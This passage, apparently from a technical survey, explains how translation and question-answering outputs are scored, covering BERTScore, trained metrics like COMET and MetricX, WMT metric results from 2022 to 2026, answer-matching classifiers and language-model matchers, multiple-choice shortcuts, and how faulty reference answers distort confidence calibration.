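$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(x_i, y_j).$$

F1 combines the two in the same way as token F1.

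In this example, the reference is "returned in 1995" and the response is "came back in 1995", a shortened version of response B. The similarities below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | returned | in | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **came** | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| **back** | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **in** | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| **1995** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The highest values in the four rows are 0.70, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.95, so precision is 0.84. The highest values in the three columns are 0.75, 0.95 and 0.95, so recall is 0.88, and F1 is 0.86. Both "came" and "back" are most similar to "returned", a match that word overlap misses.

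Suppose response C is shortened to "returned in 1994", with "returned" and "in" matching their counterparts at 0.98 and "1994" matching "1995" at 0.90. Its precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.95, so this wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. Token F1 would give the correct answer 0.57 and the wrong one 0.67. BERTScore raises both scores but leaves the gap about the same.

One version of the calculation gives rare words more weight, as does YiSi-1, a similar metric from 2019. If a year counts three times as much as a verb, and "in" a fifth as much, the correct response scores 0.88 and the wrong one 0.92. The gap is smaller than without weighting, but the wrong response still scores higher because the vectors for 1994 and 1995 are close together.

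### Learning from human ratings

BERTScore needs no human ratings. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX learn from them, mostly from ratings that the WMT conference has collected over the years. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe three kinds:

- *Direct assessment* (DA) is a score from 0 to 100, usually from people who aren't professional translators.
- *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM) asks professionals to mark each error. A minor error generally costs one point and a major error five.
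- *Error Span Annotation* (ESA) asks raters to mark the errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

Training a metric is a regression problem. Given a source text $s$, a translation $t$, a reference $r$ and a human rating $y$, the developers adjust the network $f$ to make its squared errors as small as possible:

$$\min_f \sum \left(f(s,t,r) - y\right)^2.$$

BLEURT takes only the translation and the reference as input, not the source. It was trained first on millions of Wikipedia sentences that a program had altered, and then on human ratings. COMET turns the source, translation and reference into one vector each, and a small network predicts the rating from these vectors and the differences between them. COMET-22, the version used in most of the comparisons below, was trained mainly on ratings from 2017 to 2019.

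MetricX-25 is a much larger network, built from Google's 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3. Juraska and colleagues trained it in two stages because DA ratings are plentiful and cover nearly 50 language pairs, while MQM ratings reflect more expertise but cover only seven. The first stage used DA scores on a standardised scale. The second mixed DA and MQM scores, with a label in the input indicating which kind to predict.

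They tested this recipe on 2024 data by checking how often the metric ranked two translations in the same order as people did. For English to German, accuracy was 50.4% after training on DA alone, 54.7% on MQM alone and 55.7% with both stages. But when they compared whole translation systems from English to Spanish, training on DA alone gave the highest accuracy, 82.1%, compared with 77.9% for both stages. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

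### Scoring without a reference

*Quality estimation* means scoring a translation against its source alone, without a reference translation. It can therefore rate a translation as soon as a system produces it, and it doesn't penalise a good translation for differing from a reference. CometKiwi is the quality-estimation counterpart of COMET.

MetricX-25 can score a translation with or without a reference because its training data included both kinds of example. In the same tests, adding the reference raised its accuracy on individual passages by 0.6 points for English to German and by 1.1 for Japanese to Chinese, but lowered it slightly for English to Spanish. For a metric this large, a reference seems to add little when the source text is available.

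Without a reference, a metric has no example of the language the translation should be in. Fluent Russian outranked correct Armenian for this reason in Kanojia and colleagues' experiment. MetricX-25's input names the source and target languages, including the country for languages with several major dialects. Juraska and colleagues added these names for other reasons: to help the metric recognise when text should stay untranslated, and to stop it from treating a translation between two dialects as largely untranslated.

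Quality estimation can also compare translations instead of scoring them one at a time. *PEAR* (2026) presents a metric that takes a source and two translations and predicts which is better and by how much. Training penalises the metric if swapping the translations doesn't reverse the sign of its prediction. On WMT's 2024 data, it outperformed versions with the same training data and underlying networks that scored each translation separately.

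### Why a wrong year costs so little

Response C has one wrong token in a sentence of eight words. BERTScore averages over all eight, so even a complete mismatch on the year would lower the score by only about an eighth. The actual drop is much smaller because 1994 and 1995 occur in the same kinds of sentence and so have similar vectors.

Adding "not" has a similarly small effect. Suppose a response contains eight tokens that each match a reference token with a similarity of 0.97, plus an added "not" whose best match has a similarity of 0.50. Recall stays at 0.97 because every reference token still has its match, while precision falls to 0.92. F1 is therefore 0.94, even though the response means the opposite of the reference.

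A trained metric could learn to penalize such errors heavily, but only if the rated translations contain enough of them. Amrhein and Sennrich tested COMET in 2022 and found that it wasn't sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. The evidence on negation is less direct and comes from the 2024 WMT contest, which included 137,000 test items that linguists had designed around particular grammatical problems. GEMBA, a method that prompts a general language model to rate translations, did poorly on these items overall but ranked first on German negation errors, ahead of all the trained metrics.

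Many serious errors may lower a metric's score only slightly. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had specialists rate translations of the Greek physician Galen. ChatGPT's version of one passage about drug ingredients had 13 critical errors, and the specialists scored it 0 out of 100, but its COMET score was 73.3. On an easier work by Galen, ChatGPT averaged 92.3 from the specialists and 79.9 on COMET, only 6.6 points above the COMET score for the drug passage.

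### How WMT compares metrics with people

WMT's contest has people rate the output of many translation systems, then checks how well each metric reproduces those ratings. It does this for whole systems and for single *segments*, which are now passages of about 100 words.

For systems, it uses *soft pairwise accuracy*, from Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. Ordinary pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and people put in the same order. It treats a reversal of two nearly equal systems as seriously as a reversal of the best and the worst. The soft version computes a p-value for each pair, which is near 0 if the ratings clearly favour the first system, near 1 if they clearly favour the second, and near 0.5 if the two are about equal. With $p^h$ from the human ratings, $p^m$ from the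 metric and $N$ pairs,

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(1 - |p^h - p^m|\right).$$

If human ratings slightly favor one system ($p^h = 0.45$) and the metric slightly favors the other ($p^m = 0.55$), the pair scores 0.90. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it 0.

In 2024 and 2025, the segment measure was how often a metric's scores matched human judgments of which of two translations of a passage was better, or whether they were equal. Most metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so the organisers counted differences below a threshold as ties, using the threshold that gave each metric its best result.

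### The results from 2022 to 2026

The title of the 2022 results paper from the WMT metrics shared task included the advice to stop using BLEU, because neural metrics had agreed with human ratings more closely and in more settings. The 2024 task tested whether this still held when language models wrote the translations, using English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. The trained metrics again beat BLEU and chrF, and the organisers found no particular problem with using them on output from language models.

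In 2025 the order changed. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 scorers on 16 language pairs. These are some of the averages for the 14 pairs that had references:

| Scorer | Type | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted model, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
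| Claude 4 | Prompted model, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

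General language models were best at ranking systems, while YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore were the top three at the segment level. Lavie and colleagues call the segment result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

The segment scores are also close together. Sentinel-cand evaluates a translation without using the source or the reference, so it can't check accuracy, yet it scored only 0.064 below YiSi-1 and slightly above GPT-4.1. Much of the segment score seems to depend on features visible in the translation alone, such as clumsy grammar.

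By 2026, prompted language models led on both measures. The following figures for eight translation directions come from Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, who took them from the contest's findings paper:

| Scorer | Segments | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
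| GEMBA-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

COMET-22 was slightly better than chrF on segments and worse on systems, which left chrF just ahead on average. In the Hunyuan team's own table, GEMBA-poly, which uses an older open model, scored below both. This contradicts the team's claim that all evaluators based on language models clearly beat the conventional metrics. Recent, capable models do beat them, but a suitable prompt isn't enough to make every model do so.

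### Systems tuned to a metric

The trained metrics fell in 2025 partly because developers now use them to build translation systems. A developer can reward a model during training for translations that a metric scores highly, or have the model write many translations and keep the highest-scoring one.

Either method exploits the metric's mistakes along with its good judgements. Suppose a system writes ten equally good translations of a sentence, and the metric's errors on them are independent and normally distributed. The highest of the ten scores will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of the error. Evaluating the system with the same metric will then show an improvement that doesn't exist.

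To measure the effect, Lavie and colleagues repeated their comparison using only translation systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general language models and public translation services. COMET-22's system-level agreement with human ratings rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and MetricX-25's rose from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF's hardly changed, going from 0.789 to 0.786. Tuning therefore explains most of the gap by which COMET-22 trailed chrF that year.

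In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked that year's translation systems automatically and warned that scores could be inflated. The ranking combined three trained metrics with the judgments of two language models. For English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with seven billion parameters, ranked first, and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked eighth. All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, while both language models scored Gemini higher. One would expect this pattern from a system tuned on trained metrics, but the scores alone can't prove that Shy-hunyuan-MT was tuned this way.

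Averaging several metrics only partly solves the problem. Kocmi and colleagues point out that trained metrics tend to agree with each other, so they probably share mistakes, and that some contestants had also used the language-model rater as a reward. The ranking mattered because it helped decide which systems people would evaluate and was the official result for the rest.

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. A developer who used COMET as a reward could report chrF and a sample of human ratings instead.

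### Other reasons the order changed

String and embedding metrics depend heavily on the quality of the reference. In 2025, professional translators wrote the references from scratch, and people rated these above every system in five language pairs but only near the middle of the ranking in three others. Agreement with human judgments of the systems was lower in those three pairs than in the other five, by 0.16 for YiSi-1 and 0.15 for chrF but only 0.04 for COMET-22. The three pairs may differ in other ways, but the size of the contrast suggests that good references helped chrF considerably.

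References also complicate the comparison with language models, because GPT-4.1 and the other general models were given none in 2025. TASER, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 0.549 on segments with a reference and 0.499 on those without. The missing reference could therefore account for most of the gap between GPT-4.1 and chrF.

A language model that gives round scores will often rate two translations equally. The 2025 segment measure counted such a tie as an error whenever human raters saw a difference, and its threshold could add ties but not break them. Averaging over hundreds of segments hides these ties, which would help explain why GPT-4.1 ranked first at scoring systems but much lower at scoring segments. In 2024, the organisers had already suggested that ties were the likely reason GEMBA ranked lower against ESA ratings.

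The 2026 contest replaced this measure with one from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025). For each pair of translations, it takes the difference in metric scores and the difference in human scores, then computes the Pearson correlation between the two across all pairs. Wrongly tying two translations lowers a metric's result only slightly if people saw little difference between them, while detecting the very bad translations raises it a lot. The change probably favoured language models, which also improved greatly during the year.

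COMET-22 was trained mostly on single sentences, while the contest now uses passages of several sentences. Long passages also help n-gram metrics, because a good 100-word translation will almost always share some four-word sequences with its reference. Lavie and colleagues mention length among the possible causes but didn't test it separately.

The 2025 contest added languages with few or no human ratings, and some systems answered in the wrong language, dialect or script. For English to Serbian, for instance, some wrote in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer could find the translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater achieved an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%. The chrF result is odd, since a translation in the wrong alphabet should share almost no characters with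 the reference. It is a reason to check the language of a response with a separate program, even when chrF is among the metrics.

More languages also make averages harder to interpret. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations with controlled numbers of errors and found that the metrics gave equally good translations different scores depending on the language. A system's multilingual average can therefore rise or fall because of how the metric scores one language.

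The 2026 results don't show which explanation matters most, because several conditions changed at once. The corrected and synthetic references that WMT introduced that year share more phrasing with machine output, so chrF may come closer to measuring how much correction a translation needs. Raters also saw three translations at a time, which was new to the contest, as Garland and Berger (2026) note in *Pterodactyl*. A metric's rise or fall between 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the metric itself.

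### How large a difference has to be

A gain of 0.01 on COMET is hard to interpret without knowing the metric's scale. Lavie and colleagues estimated two thresholds for each metric, using pooled data from the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. If the difference between two systems' scores exceeds the lower threshold, it is probably not due to the choice of test segments. If it exceeds the higher one, there is an 80% chance that human ratings would also show a statistically significant difference.

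| Metric | Difference probably not chance | Human ratings probably differ too |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| BERTScore | 0.0029 | 0.014 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 as rater | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A difference in metric scores has to be about three to five times as large as the smallest statistically significant difference to predict a human preference. A significance test shows only that the metric would probably rank the systems in the same order on similar texts.

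The higher threshold for BLEU also varies widely between language pairs. In the 2024 contest it was 1.4 points for Japanese to Chinese, 5.4 for English to German and 11 for English to Spanish, though the Spanish estimate was very unstable. For COMET-22 the thresholds for the same pairs were 0.021, 0.018 and 0.017. A fixed rule such as "two BLEU points is a real improvement" would have been too strict for Japanese to Chinese and far too lenient for the other two pairs.

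### Telling good translations apart

The Galen study shows how a metric can look useful on one text but not on another. Zainaldin and colleagues had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate ten passages from each of two works. One explains Galen's theory of bodily mixtures and already had two English translations. The other is a collection of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists scored each translation from 0 to 100, deducting 1, 5 or 25 points per 100 words for each minor, major or critical error.

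| | Theory | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Standard deviation | 4.8 | 26.2 |
| Correlation with BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with COMET | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with BLEU | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with BLEURT | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Across all 60 translations, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.75 with the specialists' judgments, but all of that correlation came from the recipes, where two passages full of rare ingredients had produced disastrous translations. None of the seven metrics in the study could rank the good translations of the theoretical work.

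The spread of the human scores explains part of this. Suppose a metric equals the human score plus random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its expected correlation with the human scores is 0.93 if those scores have a standard deviation of 26.2, but only 0.43 if it is 4.8, even though the metric is equally accurate in both cases. The observed correlations for the theoretical work are lower still, although with 30 translations, a true correlation of about 0.25 could easily produce an observed correlation near zero.

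This matters more as translation improves, because people are increasingly comparing systems that are all good. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, collected two Russian translations of each of 300 English passages from recent WMT contests and asked which was better. xCOMET-XXL, a large trained metric, agreed with professional linguists on 58.3% of the pairs. GPT-5.4 did no better overall, agreeing on 53.7% to 60.0% depending on which of five existing or adapted prompts it received. A more elaborate procedure that combined error reports from three language models reached 69.3%. The linguists agreed with each other on only 75.3% of the pairs, so a metric that always matched one linguist would still often disagree with another.

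## Checking whether a response matches a reference answer with a model

BERTScore and BLEURT measure how similar two texts are, and "returned in 1994" is very similar to "returned in 1995" even though the answers differ. Grading a response to a factual question requires a narrower decision about whether it gives the same answer as the reference. Researchers first trained small classifiers to make this decision and now often prompt a general language model instead. Both methods depend on a correct and complete reference.

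### When one answer can replace another

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, call this relation *answer equivalence*. Given a question and the passage it is about, an answer $a_2$ is good in place of $a_1$ if it meets two conditions:

1. $a_2$ contains at least the relevant information in $a_1$.
2. $a_2$ adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous detail.

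Despite its name, the relation holds in one direction only. In SQuAD, the reference answer to why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species is just "location". A longer answer, that Warsaw lies in the border region of several big floral regions, can replace it because the extra detail is relevant, but "location" couldn't replace the longer answer. Similarly, "rain" can't replace "infrequent rain" in an answer about Southern California's climate. Token F1 is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference. It gives the good answer about Warsaw 0.14 and the bad one about California 0.67.

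Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which types of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks about schools.

By this definition, response B, "He came back in March 1995", can replace the reference "1995". If the reference were "March 1995", response A could replace it only if a year were precise enough.

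Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of SQuAD systems' answers that didn't exactly match a reference. Raters accepted 55% of the answer-reference pairs, and two raters of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. An early version of the task asked only whether the second answer could replace the first, which often caused confusion. The final version states both conditions.

### Two small classifiers

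Bulian and colleagues used 9,090 of these rated examples to train BEM (BERT matching), a classifier built on the small language model BERT. BEM takes the response, the reference and the question, and outputs the probability that the response can replace the reference. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the raters on test examples.

| Scorer | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
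| BERTScore, best cut-off | 70.9% |
| BLEURT | 73.0% |
| LERC, best cut-off | 80.7% |
| Token F1, best cut-off | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% |

A symmetrised version of BEM reached only 84.6%, so the direction of the comparison matters. In a separate test, adding the question to the two answers raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7%, but also adding the passage lowered it to 89.5%. Only 2–3% of the examples required reading the passage closely, so for most of them it only made the input longer.

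BEM was trained only on answers that systems had copied from a passage. Bulian and colleagues warn that BEM generally accepts a response with extra detail, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even though a language model may have invented that detail.

Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, built an even smaller classifier around the rules of trivia contests, whose organisers have spent decades settling disputes about answers. They adapted seven rules, mainly from the quiz organisation NAQT and the television show *Jeopardy!*. For example, the rules allow well-known aliases and extra detail that doesn't contradict the question or the reference, but they require exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation.

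PEDANTS first predicts the type of question ("who", "when" and so on) and which rule applies. It then feeds these predictions, along with token F1, precision, recall and the words themselves, into a logistic regression, which weights each feature and returns a probability. Pairs of answers with the same word overlap can therefore get different verdicts. For example, "Joseph Biden" against "Joe Biden" and "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021" both have a token F1 of 0.5, but the rules accept the first as an alias and reject the second as an incomplete date.

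PEDANTS scores 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. In the same comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people best, but it took 140 minutes and cost $120. The three kinds of scorer also made different mistakes. The neural classifiers sometimes accepted "left" for "right" because the two words occur in similar sentences. PEDANTS doesn't recognise synonyms outside its training vocabulary, such as "chilly" for "cold". GPT-4 sometimes accepted answers that weren't precise enough, such as "2018" when the reference was "March 25, 2018".

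### What goes into the prompt

In answer matching, a general language model compares the response with one or more reference answers. The prompt contains the question, the references, the response, a definition of a match and a list of allowed verdicts. If the response includes long reasoning, the scorer can extract the final answer before the comparison. A program reads the model's verdict and counts it.

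Chandak and colleagues' prompt follows the one-directional definition. A response must cover everything in the reference, in any wording, and may be more specific, such as "Labrador" when the reference is "dog". The model gives a verdict of 0 or 1, inside tags that a program can find. SimpleQA's graders have a third verdict for responses that don't attempt an answer.

The prompt also tells the matcher to accept a number that differs from the reference by less than 1%. That tolerance is far too wide for a year. Response C's 1994 differs from 1995 by 0.05%, and response D's 2001 by 0.3%, so a matcher that applied the rule literally would accept both. A capable model will probably treat a year as a date, but a prompt for factual questions should include an explicit instruction to do so.

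Another instruction tells the matcher to check only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct. Without this instruction, a model may rely on its own knowledge. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* gives an example from GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. The question asked for the first chief minister of West Bengal, and the reference was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. GPT-3.5 accepted a response that named Bidhan Chandra Roy, perhaps because it relied on its own knowledge.

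Early matchers also struggled with long responses. On Google queries, GPT-3.5 agreed with human verdicts on 93.6% of the short answers from a traditional question-answering system, but on only 69.5% of the answers from Bing Chat, which added background and follow-up remarks. GPT-3.5 therefore ranked Bing Chat last of five systems, while people ranked it in the top two. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its agreement to 80.4% on Bing Chat's answers but lowered it to 90.2% on the short ones, so a change to the prompt needs testing on every style of response the matcher will score.

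### Why matching is usually easier than verifying

A matcher only has to decide whether a response $R$ means the same as the reference $a$, given the question $Q$. A judge without a reference has to decide whether $R$ belongs to the set of correct answers $A_Q$, which can take almost as much knowledge as answering $Q$. For example, a model that couldn't work out a compound's boiling point can still identify 373 K and 100 °C as about the same temperature.

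Chandak and colleagues tested how hard verification is by showing models one multiple-choice option at a time and asking whether it was correct. A model passed a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. Models were about as accurate on this task as they were at answering the same questions without options, and smaller models did worse at verifying.

Some answers are easier to check directly than to compare with a reference. Suppose a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop. Checking a response for a loop is quick, but checking whether it has the same structure as a reference network can be much harder. Requiring a match would also reject correct responses, because countless other networks contain loops. For such questions, a program should check for the required property instead.

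### The Jordan responses

With "1995" as the reference, a competent matcher accepts A and B and rejects C. The verdicts are the same if the reference is the full sentence "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995," because the year is the only information not already in the question. Answer matching thus avoids the error of n-gram metrics and BERTScore, which rate C above B.

The matcher also rejects D, "2001", which is correct under its instructions. Whether this is a false rejection depends on which return the question means, and even a more capable matcher couldn't determine that from the reference. A matcher that accepted D based on its own knowledge would be verifying the answer, with all the risks of verification.

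A similar case arose on *Jeopardy!*, when a clue asked which capital the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had written an encyclopedia entry about in the 19th century. The stored answer was Moscow, but a contestant said Saint Petersburg. The show's experts eventually accepted this because Saint Petersburg was the Russian capital for most of Kropotkin's life. Every automatic scorer that Li and colleagues tested marked the contestant's answer wrong.

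The matching prompt is unclear about how to judge a response that gives both years, "1995 and again in 2001". It allows additional answers if they are correct, but it also instructs the matcher not to assess correctness.

### How well modern matchers agree with people

Chandak and colleagues first tested matchers on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where a rule-based checker could determine whether a response was correct. They scored one model's responses in several ways and used Scott's pi to measure how well each method agreed with the checker. They also included a multiple-choice version of the same problems for direct comparison.

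| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Matching with DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching with Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option with the highest probability | 0.07 |

A very small matcher with a reference answer was far more reliable than a judge almost 400 times its size without one. Judging each option separately gave the model an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but this method's pi was only 0.43. The two accuracies were close because the method's errors on individual problems largely cancelled out in the total.

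The next test used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks that cover many subjects and have answers in ordinary language. Four models answered the questions without seeing the options. Two of the researchers graded about 800 responses for each benchmark against the stored answer, using web searches and calculators. They also marked whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. The analysis included only the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that passed both checks.

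On these questions, the larger recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers marked correct. The matcher's age made a large difference. Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, agreed with people only about as well as multiple-choice scoring did.

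### What multiple choice measures instead

Multiple choice agreed so poorly because picking an answer is easier than producing one. On MATH, 85% of its disagreements with the checker were cases where the model picked the right option but had failed to produce the answer without seeing the options. Some of these were lucky guesses, but the options can also reveal the answer.

To measure this, Chandak and colleagues trained the small Qwen3 model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it hadn't trained on.

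| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (without the image either) | 51% | about 10% |

Some of the clues are obvious. One chemistry question in MMLU-Pro has ten options. Nine end in "J/K", a unit of entropy, and the correct one is "0". In a biology question, the correct option is much longer than the rest. MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU because a language model wrote extra wrong ones. These make a random guess less likely to be right, but they seem to have made the correct option easier to spot.

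These figures show that a model can get a high multiple-choice score without the knowledge the benchmark is supposed to test. The model tested here was specially trained to find the clues, so ordinary models may not use them during a test.

Removing the answer options also changed the rankings. On the filtered MMLU-Pro questions, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the rankings, while small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku climbed. Changing the matcher hardly affected the rankings. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model tested reached about 60%. Those models are well behind today's, but the gap between the formats is a reason not to treat a multiple-choice score as a measure of what a model can answer without seeing options.

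Free-form testing with a matcher cost no more than multiple choice in most of the set-ups compared. Models wrote longer responses when given options, because they often solved the problem first, failed to find their answer on the list and started again.

Converting a multiple-choice benchmark shrinks it. More than half the questions failed the checks for specificity and a single answer, with especially large losses in law, psychology and history. The near-human agreement therefore applies to questions well suited to answer matching.

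### When the reference is the problem

The human graders in that study judged each response against the stored answer, so if the stored answer was wrong, a matcher and a human could agree perfectly and both be mistaken. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested scorers against the facts instead.

Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, the dataset that accompanies *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. It contains five systems' answers to Google queries and trivia questions, with human verdicts that follow the reference answers even where those contain factual errors. Feng and colleagues had two annotators recheck 400 of the answers. The annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. They agreed with a kappa of 0.74, and a third person settled their disagreements.

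The table compares eight existing scorers with FactForm, the method Feng and colleagues propose. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the language-model scorers use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For scorers that give only a yes-or-no result, the columns show the rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

| Scorer | Average score of wrong answers | Average shortfall from 1 for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
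| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Token F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Containment | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| BEM | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| PEDANTS | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Language model, five-point scale | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Language model, any score from 0 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Language model, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers. The rate is this high partly because many of the answers in the sample are full sentences and half come from those that EVOUNA marks incorrect. In an earlier pilot, where the prompt asked for concise answers, exact match rejected 42%. The two small classifiers rejected far fewer correct answers but gave high scores to wrong ones. This might be expected of BEM, since it was trained on short, copied answers.

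The language models rarely accepted a wrong answer, but the yes-or-no version rejected 20% of the correct ones. Gaps in the reference answers could explain a rejection rate that high. The annotators judged about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA to be factually correct. These made up about 22% of all the correct answers in the sample, so a matcher that reproduced EVOUNA's labels perfectly would have rejected that share.

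For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the reference answer is Cleveland, so every scorer that must follow the reference should reject "Columbus", even though it is now the right answer. For another question, about where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, the reference answer is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the yes-or-no judge rejected "Melbourne".

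This helps to explain why agreement can be almost perfect in one study and much lower in another. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5 to score answers to mathematics problems from South Korea's national university entrance exam. GPT-5 only had to decide whether the final answer equalled the official one, as 0.5 equals ½. A carefully checked exam answer seldom goes out of date, and two numbers are either equal or not. In law, the correct answer may depend on which statute was in force or on how many conditions a complete response must mention. Disagreement about what to accept can then remain even when the matcher reads both texts correctly. A published agreement rate is informative only alongside the type of question and the standard that the human graders applied.

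### How wrong labels can pick the wrong rule

Scoring errors can affect more than leaderboard rankings. A model can output a confidence that its answer is correct, and a system can abstain when this confidence is low. Because the confidence is often too high or too low, developers compare rules for adjusting it. They usually keep the rule with the lowest *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the confidence $p$ and a label that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

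In their pilot, Feng and colleagues used exact match to label the answers. On 141 test answers, the rules chosen with these labels appeared to beat the model's raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points. When humans labeled the same answers, the rules were 0.103 points worse than raw confidence.

For example, the model's raw confidence in one correct answer was $p = 1$, while an adjusted rule gave it $p = 0.72$. Exact match labelled the answer 0 because its wording differed from the reference. With that label, the squared errors are 1 for the raw confidence and 0.52 for the adjusted rule, so the adjusted rule looks better. With the correct label of 1, the errors are 0 and 0.08, so the raw confidence scores better.

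In general, let $Y$ be the true label, $s$ the scorer's label, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ the confidences from two rules. The scorer's mistake shifts the difference between their squared errors, rule $a$'s minus rule $b$'s, by

$$-2(p_a - p_b)(s - Y).$$

The shift is zero if the two rules give the same answer or the label is right. Every exact-match error in the pilot was a false rejection, so $s - Y$ was −1 for each error, and each one favoured the rule with the lower confidence.

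The chosen rules would have made a system far too cautious. With an acceptance threshold of 0.8, they accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 responses than raw confidence did, and rejected only eight more wrong ones. In a repeat with 255 new questions, the difference was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

### Consulting retrieved facts

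FactForm keeps the reference but adds a second source of evidence for answers that don't match it:

1. A language model writes Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short factual note. It never sees the response, so a wrong answer can't influence the search.
2. A second prompt asks whether the response commits to one answer and whether that answer matches a reference. A match earns 1.
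3. If there is no match, the note decides. Support earns 1 and contradiction earns 0.
4. If the note doesn't settle the matter, a less precise or partial answer earns partial credit. For a different answer, the model uses its own knowledge, and a "correct" verdict earns only 0.75.

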